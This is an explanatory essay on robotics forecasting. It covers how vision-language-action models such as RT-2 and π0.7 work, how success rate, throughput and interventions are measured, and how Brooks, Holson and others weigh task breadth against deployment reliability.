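# Task breadth and deployment reliability in robotics forecasts

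## What vision-language-action models do and how robots are judged

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Engineers usually build one on top of a model already trained on images and text from the web. Ordinary industrial robots instead repeat motions that engineers programmed by hand for one job in one place. Google announced RT-2, the first model called a VLA, in July 2023. Since then, robots have attempted a much wider range of jobs from plain instructions, and some forecasts of when robots will do housework and manual labor have changed.

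A robot's task breadth is the range of tasks, objects and places in which it can sometimes succeed. People who follow robotics forecasts disagree about whether being able to attempt many tasks means a robot will soon do them dependably. Judging this requires knowing where the breadth comes from and what "dependably" means in numbers.

### From a picture to a movement

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) adapted two vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, to control robots. Vision-language models can answer typed questions about photographs. The versions used had 5 to 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. These models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *RT-2* represented the robot's movements as tokens too, so the models could produce motions without any change to their structure.

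At each step the model receives the current camera image and a question, such as what action the robot should take to move the can near the apple. It outputs eight whole numbers. The first tells the robot whether to continue or to stop because the task is over. The next three give a change in the gripper's position along three axes, three more give a change in its rotation, and the last sets how far the gripper opens. Each number after the first picks one of 256 equal steps across its possible range. *RT-2* (Chebotar and Yu, 2023), Google DeepMind's summary for general readers, gives the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The position numbers describe a small shift from the gripper's current position, so the model doesn't have to output the can's location in the room. The arm moves a little, the camera takes a new picture, and the model gets the same question again. A simple task can take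 dozens of these rounds.

The training data combined web material, mostly captioned images and questions about images, with robot demonstrations, more than 130,000 of them according to the newsletter Understanding AI. People recorded the demonstrations over 17 months in an office kitchen by steering 13 robots by remote control. The demonstrations covered a handful of skills: picking things up, moving one object near another, standing objects upright, knocking them over, opening and closing drawers, and putting things into containers and taking them out. Robot data made up about half of the mix for the PaLI-X version and about two thirds for the PaLM-E version.

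RT-2 was too large to run on the robot, so it ran in a data center and sent commands over the network. The largest version sent one to three commands a second and the smallest about five. The ideal is around 50, according to Understanding AI, and the low rate made the robot's motion jerky.

### What RT-2 could do

The natural comparison is RT-1, Google's earlier model, which had 35 million parameters and learned from the same robot demonstrations without a pretrained vision-language model. Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials. The table gives success rates in percent for the main groups.

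| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55 billion) | RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the robot data | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| New objects, easy / hard | 31 / 43 | 70 / 62 | 84 / 76 |
| New backgrounds, easy / hard | 71 / 9 | 96 / 48 | 75 / 71 |
| New environments, easy / hard | 26 / 14 | 63 / 35 | 36 / 33 |
| Average of the unseen conditions | 32 | 62 | 62 |
| Instructions about symbols | 16 | 82 | 36 |
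| Instructions that need reasoning | 16 | 46 | 43 |
| Instructions about people | 20 | 53 | 43 |

Web knowledge did not improve performance on familiar tasks, where RT-1 already had a 92% success rate. It did help with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, where the average success rate nearly doubled, and with instructions that no demonstration had contained, such as moving a banana to the sum of two plus one. A 5-billion-parameter version trained from scratch, without the web pretraining, averaged 9% on the unseen conditions, while the same network with pretraining reached 42% to 44%. This is good evidence that the breadth came from the web data and not just from a bigger network.

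The best-known trial used a drink can and framed photographs of Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Snoop Dogg. When told to move the can to Taylor Swift, the robot picked it up and carried it toward her photograph. Karol Hausman, then on the RT-2 team, told Understanding AI that this was the moment it "clicked", because the robot data had never included her.

The measured result is more modest than the video. The team ran each of three celebrity instructions five times. The larger RT-2 succeeded in 8 of the 15 runs (53%), and RT-1 succeeded in 3. The paper gives no separate figure for the Swift instruction. A robot that always delivered the can but chose a photograph at random would average 5 successes in 15 runs, and would get 8 or more about one time in eleven, so the celebrity trials alone are weak evidence. The symbol tests are stronger evidence because they covered ten instructions with five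 runs each, and RT-2 succeeded in 82% of runs while RT-1 succeeded in 16%.

### Where the web knowledge stopped

Brohan and colleagues write that the robot does not "acquire any ability to perform new motions" from the web data. Its skills stayed within those in the demonstrations, but it learned to use them in new ways. The researchers think the limit came from too little variety of skills in the robot dataset. RT-2 did poorly at grasping an object by its handle, wiping with a towel, folding, and following instructions with several layers of indirection. In a separate tabletop set-up where the robot pushes objects, it went to the right object but then lost control of it. A pen rolled off the table, and a banana turned because the robot pushed it far from its center of mass.

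Google's public announcement could be read to mean that RT-2 had learned a new movement, which its developers denied. In *Speaking robot*, Vanhoucke (2023) wrote that RT-2 has an idea of how to throw away trash "even though it's never been trained to take that action". This is compatible with the paper if "action" means the purpose and not the movement. The demonstrations included putting an object into a container, and RT-2 learned from web data that an empty chip bag is trash and that trash goes in the bin.

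In the interview where he recalled the excitement, Hausman also called the can demonstration "totally unimpressive" as a display of what a robot can do. The two remarks are compatible because the robot's understanding of the instruction was new, even though it handled the can clumsily.

Later models can do more. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a robot folded laundry even though its developers had no laundry data for that robot. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a successor that controls whole humanoids.

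### Three meanings of "generalization"

Robotics papers use "generalization" for different achievements. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by what changes relative to a starting task such as "put carrot on plate". A change is semantic if the instruction differs, visual if the camera's first image differs, and behavioral if an expert would have to move differently. Rewording the instruction as "put the orange object on the plate" is a purely semantic change, a new tablecloth is purely visual, and a more slippery carrot is behavioral. Instructions that use celebrity names are semantic changes, in a class called internet knowledge.

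For forecasts, these become three abilities. The first is understanding a new instruction, or semantic generalization. The robot draws on knowledge from images and text to carry out a request about something absent from its own training data. The second is working in a new place, which is part of transfer, the ability to keep performance in homes, with objects or on tasks not used in training. The third is making a new movement. RT-2 did well on the first, for its time. In tests that consisted mainly of picking up and placing objects, it did about half as well in new surroundings as in familiar ones. Its developers did not claim it could make new movements.

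The second and third are harder to separate than they look. Gao and colleagues class a different surface height or more clutter as both a visual and a behavioral change, because the arm has to take another path. A stranger's kitchen has both, so a robot that copes with a new tablecloth in the laboratory has handled only the easier part of what it would face in a new home.

More recent measurements still show new movements lagging. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) tested a later Google model separately on changed instructions, changed scenes and changed movements. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, lists scores on the two-armed ALOHA robot of 0.76 for instructions, 0.81 for scenes and 0.54 for movements. These progress scores give credit for partly completed tasks, so 0.76 does not mean that 76% of attempts succeeded. The sets also differ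 in difficulty. The team describes a new task in a new place as the most comprehensive test, yet the model scored 0.70 there, higher than on movements alone. The lower movement score therefore only suggests that new movements are harder for the model. Understanding instructions also remains a problem across the field. Gao and colleagues found that open-source VLAs often struggle with semantic changes despite their pretraining on web text.

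### Measuring one job: loading the dishwasher

Suppose a household wants a robot to load the dishwasher after dinner. In each attempt, the robot has to take 24 dirty items from the counter, rack each one so that the water reaches it, and close the door.

The success rate is the share of attempts that complete the whole task to a stated standard without human help. Here the standard might be that nothing breaks and nothing stays on the counter. Throughput is the number of successful tasks per unit of time, in this case finished loads per hour. An intervention is any human action, on site or remote, that the robot needs in order to continue or to finish properly. A person picking up a dropped fork counts, and so does an operator in another city steering the arm for ten seconds. Unattended operation means working for a stated period with nobody watching or standing by to intervene.

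Now take three robots, with invented figures. Each makes 100 attempts, and a person steps in once whenever an attempt fails.

| Robot | Time per attempt | Success rate | Successful loads per hour | Time between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, slow and careful | 2 hours | 95% | about 0.5 | 40 hours |
| B, fast and careless | 12 minutes | 60% | 3 | 30 minutes |
| C, cannot grip wine glasses | 24 minutes | 0% | 0 | 24 minutes |

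Robot A might suit a family that goes to bed after dinner, but it would be useless in a restaurant. Robot B finishes about six times as many loads per hour as A, but somebody has to come to the kitchen every half hour. Robot C racks 22 of the 24 items every time, so it never completes a load. C would still score about 0.92 under a scoring rule with partial credit, such as the one in Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024), where clearing half the objects from a table earns 0.5.

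If an attempt takes *t* hours on average, a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, and each failure requires one intervention, then throughput is *p*/*t* and the time between interventions is *t*/(1 − *p*). Speeding up a robot without raising its success rate therefore increases throughput but shortens the time between interventions. Even a robot with a fairly high success rate can need frequent human help. In *Habilis-β*, Tommoro Robotics (2026) ran its own model for an hour on a humanoid doing a logistics job. The robot succeeded in 82.7% of attempts and completed 124 tasks, but needed a person every 137 seconds on average. Because the company was testing its own product, these results are, if anything, probably better than an independent test would find.

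Throughput can also improve when the success rate has little room to rise, so the success rate alone can hide progress. *π\*0.6* (2025), a paper on a model that improves through practice on the robot, reports that success at folding T-shirts and shorts was already close to its maximum before the last stage of training, yet throughput still rose by a significant margin afterwards.

Test procedures can also make a robot look better than it is. Experimenters commonly reset the scene by hand before each attempt. Nobody does this in actual use, so small errors accumulate. For example, a plate racked crookedly blocks the slot for the next one. Tommoro Robotics found in early experiments that models that did well in single trials could "deteriorate rapidly under repetition".

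*PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for VLAs on real robots, shows speed and success on a single curve. The curve plots *F*(*t*), the probability that the robot has finished successfully by time *t*, and counts an outright failure as an attempt that never finishes. It levels off at the success rate, and it rises earlier for a faster robot. Robot B's curve reaches 60% at around 12 minutes and stays there. Robot A's is flat at zero for about two hours and then climbs to 95%. A test with a 30-minute limit would report 60% for B and 0% for A, and a three-hour limit would reverse the ranking. According to the same paper, most published evaluations of VLAs use one fixed time limit and 25 attempts or fewer per condition, with no confidence intervals.

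None of these figures shows that a robot can work unattended. Robot A goes 40 hours between interventions, but if one of its five failures is broken glass in the door seal, the owner may not want to leave the house while it works. A robot also hasn't worked unattended if a supervisor watched it all day, even if the supervisor never had to intervene.

For forecasting useful robots, deployment reliability means success rate, throughput and time between interventions, measured together under the conditions of real use. Brohan and colleagues reported success rates for RT-2, but their results tables don't include throughput, human help, or how long the robot could run alone.

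## The case for forecasting reliability separately from breadth

A robot with great task breadth can try to load a stranger's dishwasher, fold the laundry and wipe the table. To be worth buying, it must also succeed nearly every time, work at a useful speed and operate without supervision. Some roboticists forecast breadth, reliability, speed and autonomy separately. They think news about one should change only the part of the forecast that depends on it.

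Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that, by 2035, a company will sell a robot that does a home's laundry, dishes and tidying at a useful speed with nobody standing by. The numbers here are invented. She gives a 50% chance that some robot will have enough breadth by then and, if one does, a 20% chance that it will also be reliable and fast enough to work alone. Her forecast is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Then a company releases a video of a robot doing dozens of chores from plain instructions. She raises the 50% to 90% but keeps the 20%, so her forecast rises to 18%. Even if she were certain about breadth, her forecast would be only 20%.

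In symbols, *P*(milestone) = *P*(breadth) × *P*(the rest | breadth), where the last factor is the probability of adequate success, speed and unattended operation if the breadth exists. Evidence that bears only on breadth cannot raise the forecast above that last factor. A forecaster who moves from 10% to 50% after the video must therefore also believe that the last factor has risen from 20% to at least 50%. That belief may be justified, but it requires evidence about reliability, or evidence that whatever produced the breadth also produces reliability.

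A video gives a forecaster very little evidence of reliability. If a team films five attempts and publishes the best one, a robot that succeeds in half its attempts will produce a successful clip 97% of the time, and a robot that succeeds in 99% of attempts will almost always produce one. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the clip is if the robot is reliable than if it isn't, is about 1.03, so the clip should barely change anyone's opinion of the robot's reliability. An uncut ten-hour recording would be much better evidence.

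A demonstration sometimes justifies a large change in a forecast. If the forecaster had started with 5% for breadth and 80% for the rest, her forecast would have been 4%, and she would have raised it to 72% after the same video. People who think breadth was the main obstacle start with numbers more like these.

### One performance and general competence

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot and former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, thinks people routinely skip the second estimate. One of the forecasting mistakes he listed in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017) is to infer from a machine's performance on one task what else it can do, a habit that works well with people. When somebody tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, we assume he knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. The image-labeling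 programs of the time had no such knowledge. In the adapted version, MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, Brooks wrote that people who hear that a robot has done a task assume it has the competence of a person who can do that task.

The Frisbee example is out of date. Vision-language models, including the ones inside RT-2, can answer questions like these about a photograph. A 2017 forecast that machines would long be unable to do so would have been wrong within about six years.

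Brooks's argument holds up better for physical skills. In an interview excerpted by MIT News, he said that seeing a robot do one thing "fools us into thinking that it has the same general competence as a human". A person who can fold one shirt can fold a different one, on another table and in different light, and can do it again tomorrow. Seeing a robot fold a shirt is no reason to assume it can do any of this, or do it at the same speed.

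In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks uses this mistake to explain the hype about chatbots, but he attributes the hype about humanoids mainly to two others. People expect robots to get cheaper at the rate computers did, and they expect a laboratory demonstration to lead to deployment at scale within a year or two. The belief about deployment matters more here because it leaves almost no time for making a robot reliable.

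*Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* estimates that a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a lab demonstration of the target task before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time. Each additional nine takes another ten years, so 99.99% reliability comes at least 20 years after the demonstration. Brooks repeated the rule in his 2025 slides, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*. His reason is that graduate students help the robot through its demonstration in a laboratory, whereas a customer has nobody to help on the 8,354th attempt. Engineers need years to find out how a method fails and build defenses against each failure.

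The rule summarizes one person's experience over almost five decades, and he offers no dataset for it. It also doesn't specify what a robot has to do 99.9% of the time. If the robot racks each of the dishwasher's 24 dirty items correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 97.6% of loads. To complete 99.9% of loads, it would have to get 99.996% of items right. At ten years per nine, requiring 99.9% reliability for loads instead of items delays the date by about 14 years. Brooks's rule is therefore more useful as a claim that the stage after the demonstration is long than as a way to calculate dates.

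### What Brooks predicts for humanoids

Brooks has published dated forecasts since January 2018 and scores them every year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) adds two forecasts about humanoid robots for the ten years to the end of 2035. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he allows that it may improve markedly. He also predicts that walking humanoids will stay too unsafe to be close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems.

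He has separate reasons for dexterity and safety. On dexterity, he thinks companies are collecting the wrong data, because human hands depend on a rich sense of touch and nobody is recording it. On safety, a walking robot has to use a lot of energy to stay upright, and he estimates that the danger grows with roughly the cube of its weight, so a robot twice as heavy would be about eight times as dangerous. Makers can build lighter robots, but these can't carry much or hold up an elderly person.

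Brooks also lists problems he thinks people must overlook to believe the makers' promises. He says the robots can't get up after a fall, their batteries last for minutes, and all their in-person demonstrations of manipulation and all current plans for putting them in customers' homes involve remote control. One chief executive has nevertheless predicted humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030. Brooks has a commercial interest in this argument, since he co-founded Robust.AI, which sells wheeled warehouse robots. He also has unusual experience, because Rethink Robotics, another of his companies, delivered thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories.

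Rodney Brooks's 2018 forecasts separated demonstrations from products. For a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, his earliest dates were 2026 for a lab demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from summer 2026, he wrote that the two product dates are "in real danger" because nobody has yet shown the capability in a lab. He thinks the homes in current humanoid videos are more like movie sets, with wide, clear walkways and nobody around.

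### Holson's household challenges

The roboticist Benjie Holson used to think home robots were as far off as Brooks does, but he changed his mind. In September 2025 he posted the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of 15 household tasks graded bronze, silver and gold. Opening a door with a round knob was one of the easier tasks. The silver tasks included cooking and plating a sunny-side-up egg, and the gold tasks included buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt and opening a door with a key. He wanted to shift attention from dancing and sports to laundry and meals.

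Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that within months, a robot from Physical Intelligence had met 11 of the 15 challenges, some at gold level. Its tasks included cleaning windows, putting peanut butter on bread and handling a bag for dog waste. Another company, Sunday Robotics, completed the bronze task of rolling up matched socks. Holson called the speed "wild". The magazine writes that he had expected the challenges to take years, but by his own account he had expected some bronze tasks to be completed in the first month or two, silver and gold ones over the next six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half.

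He then changed his forecast for home robots from "at least 15 years" to "at least six". He said he had expected it to take much longer before a robot could plausibly do something useful in a human space, "even as a demo". But he told Scientific American that there is still "a long road" between a lab video and a product he can sell.

His forecast is therefore the sum of two waits, one until the first useful demonstration and one from there to a product. If he always expected the second wait to be at least six years, his old forecast put the demonstration about nine years away, and that wait is now over. Holson didn't publish this breakdown, and subtracting one minimum from another gives only a rough estimate. But his explanation is entirely about the demonstration, and he gave no reason to think the second wait had become shorter. Six years from 2026 puts home robots in 2032 at the earliest.

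Robots finished some tasks only perhaps a year early, yet this took nine years off a forecast, probably because Holson learned something about what hardware a robot needs. He had chosen tasks that he expected to be too hard for robots with only cameras and simple grippers, and he thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. Touch sensors are fragile, expensive and much less developed than cameras, so good ones could have been many years away. But Physical Intelligence used no force sensing. Its robot's cameras show the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the model learns how to respond from many recorded demonstrations.

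This is also evidence against part of Brooks's case. He says that learning from images can't produce humanlike dexterity because the data leave out touch, and Holson also thought, wrongly, that these tasks required touch. Brooks's forecast still stands because it compares robots in real use with human hands. Spreading peanut butter doesn't require humanlike dexterity, and a count of completed challenges doesn't measure how often the robot failed at them.

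Holson named reliability and safety as the biggest remaining bottleneck. He said the robot might not work if someone put it at "a different table with different lighting" and gave it a different sock. Each step toward working in more situations seems to need about ten times as much data, which turns days of collection into weeks or months. So he considered the 11 completed challenges strong evidence that robots can do such tasks, but little evidence that they'll do them reliably.

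### Robotaxis as a precedent

Holson supported his long second stage by comparing it to Waymo, Google's self-driving car company. He said Waymo was driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. The 15-year gap depends on which events one counts as the start and end.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a self-driving car on a freeway outside Munich, and a 2012 ride in one of Google's cars onto Highway 101 in California and safely back to the office. The wait from the first convincing demonstration to Holson's ride was 12 years if the 2012 trip counts as that demonstration, or 37 years if the 1987 car does.

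The finishing date is also uncertain. Waymo opened its driverless cars to the paying public around Phoenix in October 2020, so Holson's date of 2024 reflects where he wanted a ride as much as the state of the technology. Brooks notes that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, ran a regular service in San Francisco that anyone could use through an app until it suspended operations in late 2023. For Google's cars alone, the gap between demonstration and paid service was between 8 and 15 years.

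Even at the later date, the cars weren't operating unattended. Brooks reports that remote staff give them instructions when they get stuck, and that gig workers go out to close doors that passengers leave open. He passes on a belief that remote staff step in every few miles, but this is hard to check because the companies don't publish the figure.

During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at many intersections with dead traffic lights and blocked them. Waymo said its cars normally treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. An average time between interventions can therefore seem adequate on ordinary days but fail to show whether staff can keep up when many cars need help at once. A household robot company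 with one remote operator for every fifty homes would have the same problem if a software update left all fifty robots needing help at the same time.

Brooks has also kept a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives made up to 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none has come true. He chose the predictions himself and is strict about what counts as driverless, but 0 out of 18 is a poor record for people extrapolating from cars that could already drive themselves.

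The same scorecard shows a risk in the other direction. In 2018 Brooks forecast that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He doesn't count this as an error, because people help the cars remotely and the cars are more limited than human drivers in where they stop. A forecaster who asked only whether a passenger could order a ride with nobody in the front seats would call Brooks much too pessimistic. They would disagree because the 2018 forecast didn't specify how much remote help was acceptable.

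The choice of precedent also affects a forecast. Brooks says he was surprised by SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times in the eight years before his forecasts and has now flown 582 times, with one failed booster. Rockets resemble laundry robots no more than cars do, but Falcon 9 shows that complicated machines don't always take longer than a sceptic expects.

The table puts these dates beside the forecasts.

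| Case | First demonstration | Product or service | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 2018: robot that gets around almost any US home | 2026 at the earliest | 2030 (expensive) or 2035 (affordable) at the earliest | 4 or 9 |
| Brooks, 2018: robot that carries a package indoors | 2025 at the earliest | 2028 at the earliest | 3 |
| Brooks's general rule | any year | when it works 99.9% of the time | at least 10 |
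| Holson's revised forecast for home robots | late 2025 | 2032 at the earliest | at least 6 |
| Google's and Waymo's cars | 2009 or 2012 | 2020 or 2024 | 8 to 15 |

The gaps in Brooks's 2018 forecasts are shorter than his rule allows, which fits his remark that he has been a little too optimistic overall. Holson's six years is also below the range for cars. A forecaster who applied the car record directly to home robots would expect them between about 2033 and 2040.

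### Delivery robots

Sidewalk delivery robots are a useful second case because they're much less dangerous than cars. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organization METR, Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, recalls visiting George Mason University six years earlier to see Starship's robots. He describes them as boxes on wheels that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they looked about to be everywhere. Starship is now far bigger, but the robots aren't everywhere.

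Lee admits he can't say exactly why, but he doubts the company needed any major technical breakthrough. He guesses the reasons are a mixture of engineering work to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, the human labor they still need, and thin profit margins. Brooks counts at least three people for every delivery: someone puts the food in, the customer takes it out, and a remote operator is always available to take over. The customer does little work, but the price of a lunch has to cover the operator's wages.

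*Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* goes further and claims that the companies sell universities the appearance of being at the forefront rather than a real robot service. Brooks gives no figures for this claim, which is hard to reconcile with Starship's growth. Lee's account is more believable, since the robots deliver real lunches and the remaining costs slow their spread.

### Whether housework needs the same long wait

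People who expect home robots sooner can reply, largely correctly, that a car is the wrong comparison because a folding error does far less harm than a crash. If a robot folds 30 items per load and gets 97% of them right, it leaves about one badly folded item, which its owner can refold or ignore. A car that handled 97% of junctions correctly would soon kill someone. Brooks's own career supports the reply. Roombas get stuck, and Brooks notes that they have a handle so the owner can pick them up, yet iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes.

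Low-stakes errors strengthen some household forecasts more than others, though. The Roomba does one job, and nearly all its mistakes are of one harmless kind. A robot that does everything will also handle glass, hot pans and medicine, sometimes with children nearby, so the most dangerous job its owner lets it do determines how reliable it has to be. The owner could restrict it to laundry, but would then have little use for its breadth.

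A walking robot can also hurt someone by falling over, even if its task is trivial. Holson says the energy it needs to catch its balance makes it unsafe. He prefers "centaur" robots, which have arms and a head on a wheeled base, and thinks they're much easier to make safe quickly.

Delivery robots entered service early because their low speed and harmless cargo meant errors did little damage, but six years later the cost of repairs and human help still limited them. The reply is therefore a good reason to expect a laundry robot on sale well before Brooks's rule would allow, probably with its owner or a remote operator correcting its mistakes, but a weak reason to expect a robot that runs a house alone.

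Another reply is that learned robot policies may improve faster than early driving software did. Eleven challenges in about three months is some evidence for this. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to follow the pattern of language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time by training on very broad data. She thinks robots' "brains" are a bigger obstacle than their bodies, and that the same was true of cars.

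Holson remarks that each step takes ten times as much data as the one before, but how much this slows improvement depends on how many people collect the data. If the first version needs three days of demonstrations, the next three steps need 30, 300 and 3,000 days. The last step would take one crew more than eight years, but a hundred crews could do it in a month. If Holson's ratio holds, collecting the data will be expensive, but a rich company can avoid much of the delay by hiring more crews.

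Rare events are harder to handle. Brooks argues that self-driving took so long because roads produce many odd situations, such as tumbleweeds and flying sheets of styrofoam. People handle these with general abilities unrelated to driving, and a system without such abilities has to be trained for each situation. VLAs may partly avoid this problem because they get general knowledge from the web, but RT-2 did not learn any new movements from it. A VLA may identify a wine glass as fragile and still be unable to catch one that is slipping.

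Lee replies to Cotra that nobody could predict how long the last gains in reliability would take for self-driving cars. He says Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, and people tried and failed to extrapolate from there to 99.99%. This is a reason to distrust any fixed number of years, including Brooks's ten years per nine and Holson's six. Faster learning could make the wait after a demonstration much shorter than it was for cars, but no robot maker has yet completed that stage with a learned general-purpose policy. A better model also wouldn't fix some problems, such as Lee's example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out.

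## The case that breadth was the main obstacle

The forecaster who went from 4% to 72% after one video assigns an 80% chance that a robot with enough breadth will also be reliable, fast and able to work alone. Her best reason for that figure is that robots with very little breadth already do their jobs dependably. Factory arms weld the same joint on car frames thousands of times. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers in working warehouses, and Amazon's Vulcan picks items as different as books and bags of Skittles out of storage pods. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) estimate from interviews with roboticists that the reliability of such warehouse robots is above 99%, and possibly 99.9%.

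On this view, engineers have long known how to make a robot repeat a job, and robots stayed out of homes because nobody could make one cope with new objects and new rooms. Progress on that problem removes the main obstacle, so it justifies a large update to forecasts.

Lack of breadth may also cause most of the failures that look like unreliability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot succeeds 98% of the time with things like those in its training data and 30% of the time with everything else. If 60% of what it encounters in a new home is familiar, it succeeds in 71% of its attempts. Handling familiar things perfectly would raise that success rate only to 72%. Broader training that made 95% of what it encounters familiar would raise the success rate to 95%, even if the robot handled familiar things no better.

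The argument depends on the 98% success rate with familiar things, however. If that rate were only 80%, more breadth could not raise the robot's overall success rate above 80%.

### Why a home might accept a slow, fallible robot

Rivière and Denain reviewed 14 tasks in factories, homes and navigation for success, speed, cost and transfer. They concluded that transfer "is the bottleneck that separates demos from deployment". Most demonstrations show a robot after fine-tuning, which is further training of a general model on data from one task, site or robot. For example, a Physical Intelligence robot turned a key in a lockbox and in a door. But it lined the key up without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks, a skill few people would pay for.

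Factory managers can arrange the building around a robot and keep it that way, but a home changes all the time. Rivière and Denain think owners won't want to retrain a robot after buying new pans or a different duvet, so they rank range and robustness above speed and per-task reliability for household robots.

This ranking depends partly on definitions. A robot that folds shirts perfectly on one table and badly on another has high per-task reliability in the lab but low deployment reliability across real homes. Rivière and Denain would call this a failure of transfer and Brooks would probably call it unreliability, but the owner would return the robot in either case.

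Their point about speed is more substantial. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day. In a factory, the longer hours help less than they seem to, because a robot four times slower than a person does only five hours' worth of human work in that time. In a home, slowness hardly matters. A robot that takes half an hour over the laundry still saves its owner's time, and one that works while the owner is out could be five times slower than a person and still be useful.

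Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large consumer market even at about $20,000. These are the chores people request most in surveys. They base the price on a payback calculation. A professional cleaner in the US costs an average of $175 a visit, so a household that hires one weekly would recover the $20,000 in about two years. A household that hires one every two weeks would need more than four years, and the calculation leaves out repairs and assumes that the robot does everything the cleaner did. The price is realistic, since 1X asks $20,000, or $500 a month, for its Neo humanoid.

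The 90% threshold is more open to dispute. A robot that does three chores a day would fail about twice a week at 90% reliability and about once a year at Brooks's 99.9%. Much of the disagreement about dates comes from this choice of threshold.

*Where Autonomy Works* also contains evidence that transfer isn't the only bottleneck. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about a 52% success rate on Holson's household challenges even though the company had fine-tuned them on those tasks, so poor transfer can't explain most of the failures. Rivière and Denain write that the hardest tasks they reviewed aren't yet reliable enough for widespread commercial use under any approach. *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Sequoia Capital's interview with Hausman and his colleague Tobi Springenberg, shows a similar concern among people who build the models: real deployment exposes a need for better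 robustness and throughput. Sequoia is an investor in Physical Intelligence.

### What π0.7 did without demonstrations

The best evidence for the breadth view came in April 2026 with Physical Intelligence's π0.7. The company's tests included tasks for which it had deliberately collected no demonstrations. Holson's challenges had been a weaker test of transfer because, as he told Scientific American, somebody first steered the robot through each task hundreds of times.

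The model has about 5 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on robot demonstrations, videos of people, web material and recordings of robots performing tasks badly. Poor recordings can teach a model poor habits, so the developers labeled robot recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, its prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. A second model can generate a picture of how the scene should look after the next step, which the robot uses as a target.

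The robot needed only an instruction to do short tasks such as pressing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping a pair of headphones and spinning a desk fan. To test whether variety in the training data was responsible, the company trained one version without the most varied 20% of its robot data and another without a random 20%. The version without the most varied data did much worse on new short tasks.

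The model could also transfer a skill to a different robot. It folded T-shirts with two heavy industrial arms 80% of the time, although nobody had recorded laundry folding on those arms. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, steering the same arms by remote control, succeeded 80.6% of the time. This is a modest standard, since they had never tried the task on these arms, which are awkward to steer. Each operator made only three attempts, so their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

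The robot needed a person to tell it each step to finish longer tasks properly, such as toasting a bagel, so this coaching counts as an intervention. But the researchers then trained a high-level model on the coaches' instructions so that it could give the steps in their place. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this model as with a human coach. A developer could therefore add a task by talking the robot through it several times instead of recording hundreds of demonstrations.

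Physical Intelligence reports that success on tasks in the training data often exceeds 90%, while new tasks, or familiar tasks on a new robot, succeed 60% to 80% of the time. If 92% and 70% are typical, a robot in a home where half the tasks were new would succeed 81% of the time. Broader training that made every task familiar would raise that to 92%, which just passes Rivière and Denain's 90% but means about 80 times as many failures as Brooks's 99.9%. On these figures, breadth is the main obstacle only if owners will accept a robot that fails at 8% of chores.

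The same paper reports that π0.7 matched the company's specialist models at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, sometimes with higher throughput. A broad model can therefore be as dependable as a narrow one. But π0.7 had learned from recordings of those specialists at work. A version trained without recordings of autonomous robots did significantly worse on all these tasks, so the result doesn't show that breadth alone made π0.7 reliable.

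### The air fryer

The company's best-known test used an air fryer. When told only to load a sweet potato into it, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. With step-by-step coaching it did much better. Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, said in an article carried by Business Ghana that the robot succeeded 5% of the time in an early version of the experiment, and that the rate rose to 95% after the team spent about half an hour refining its explanation of the task.

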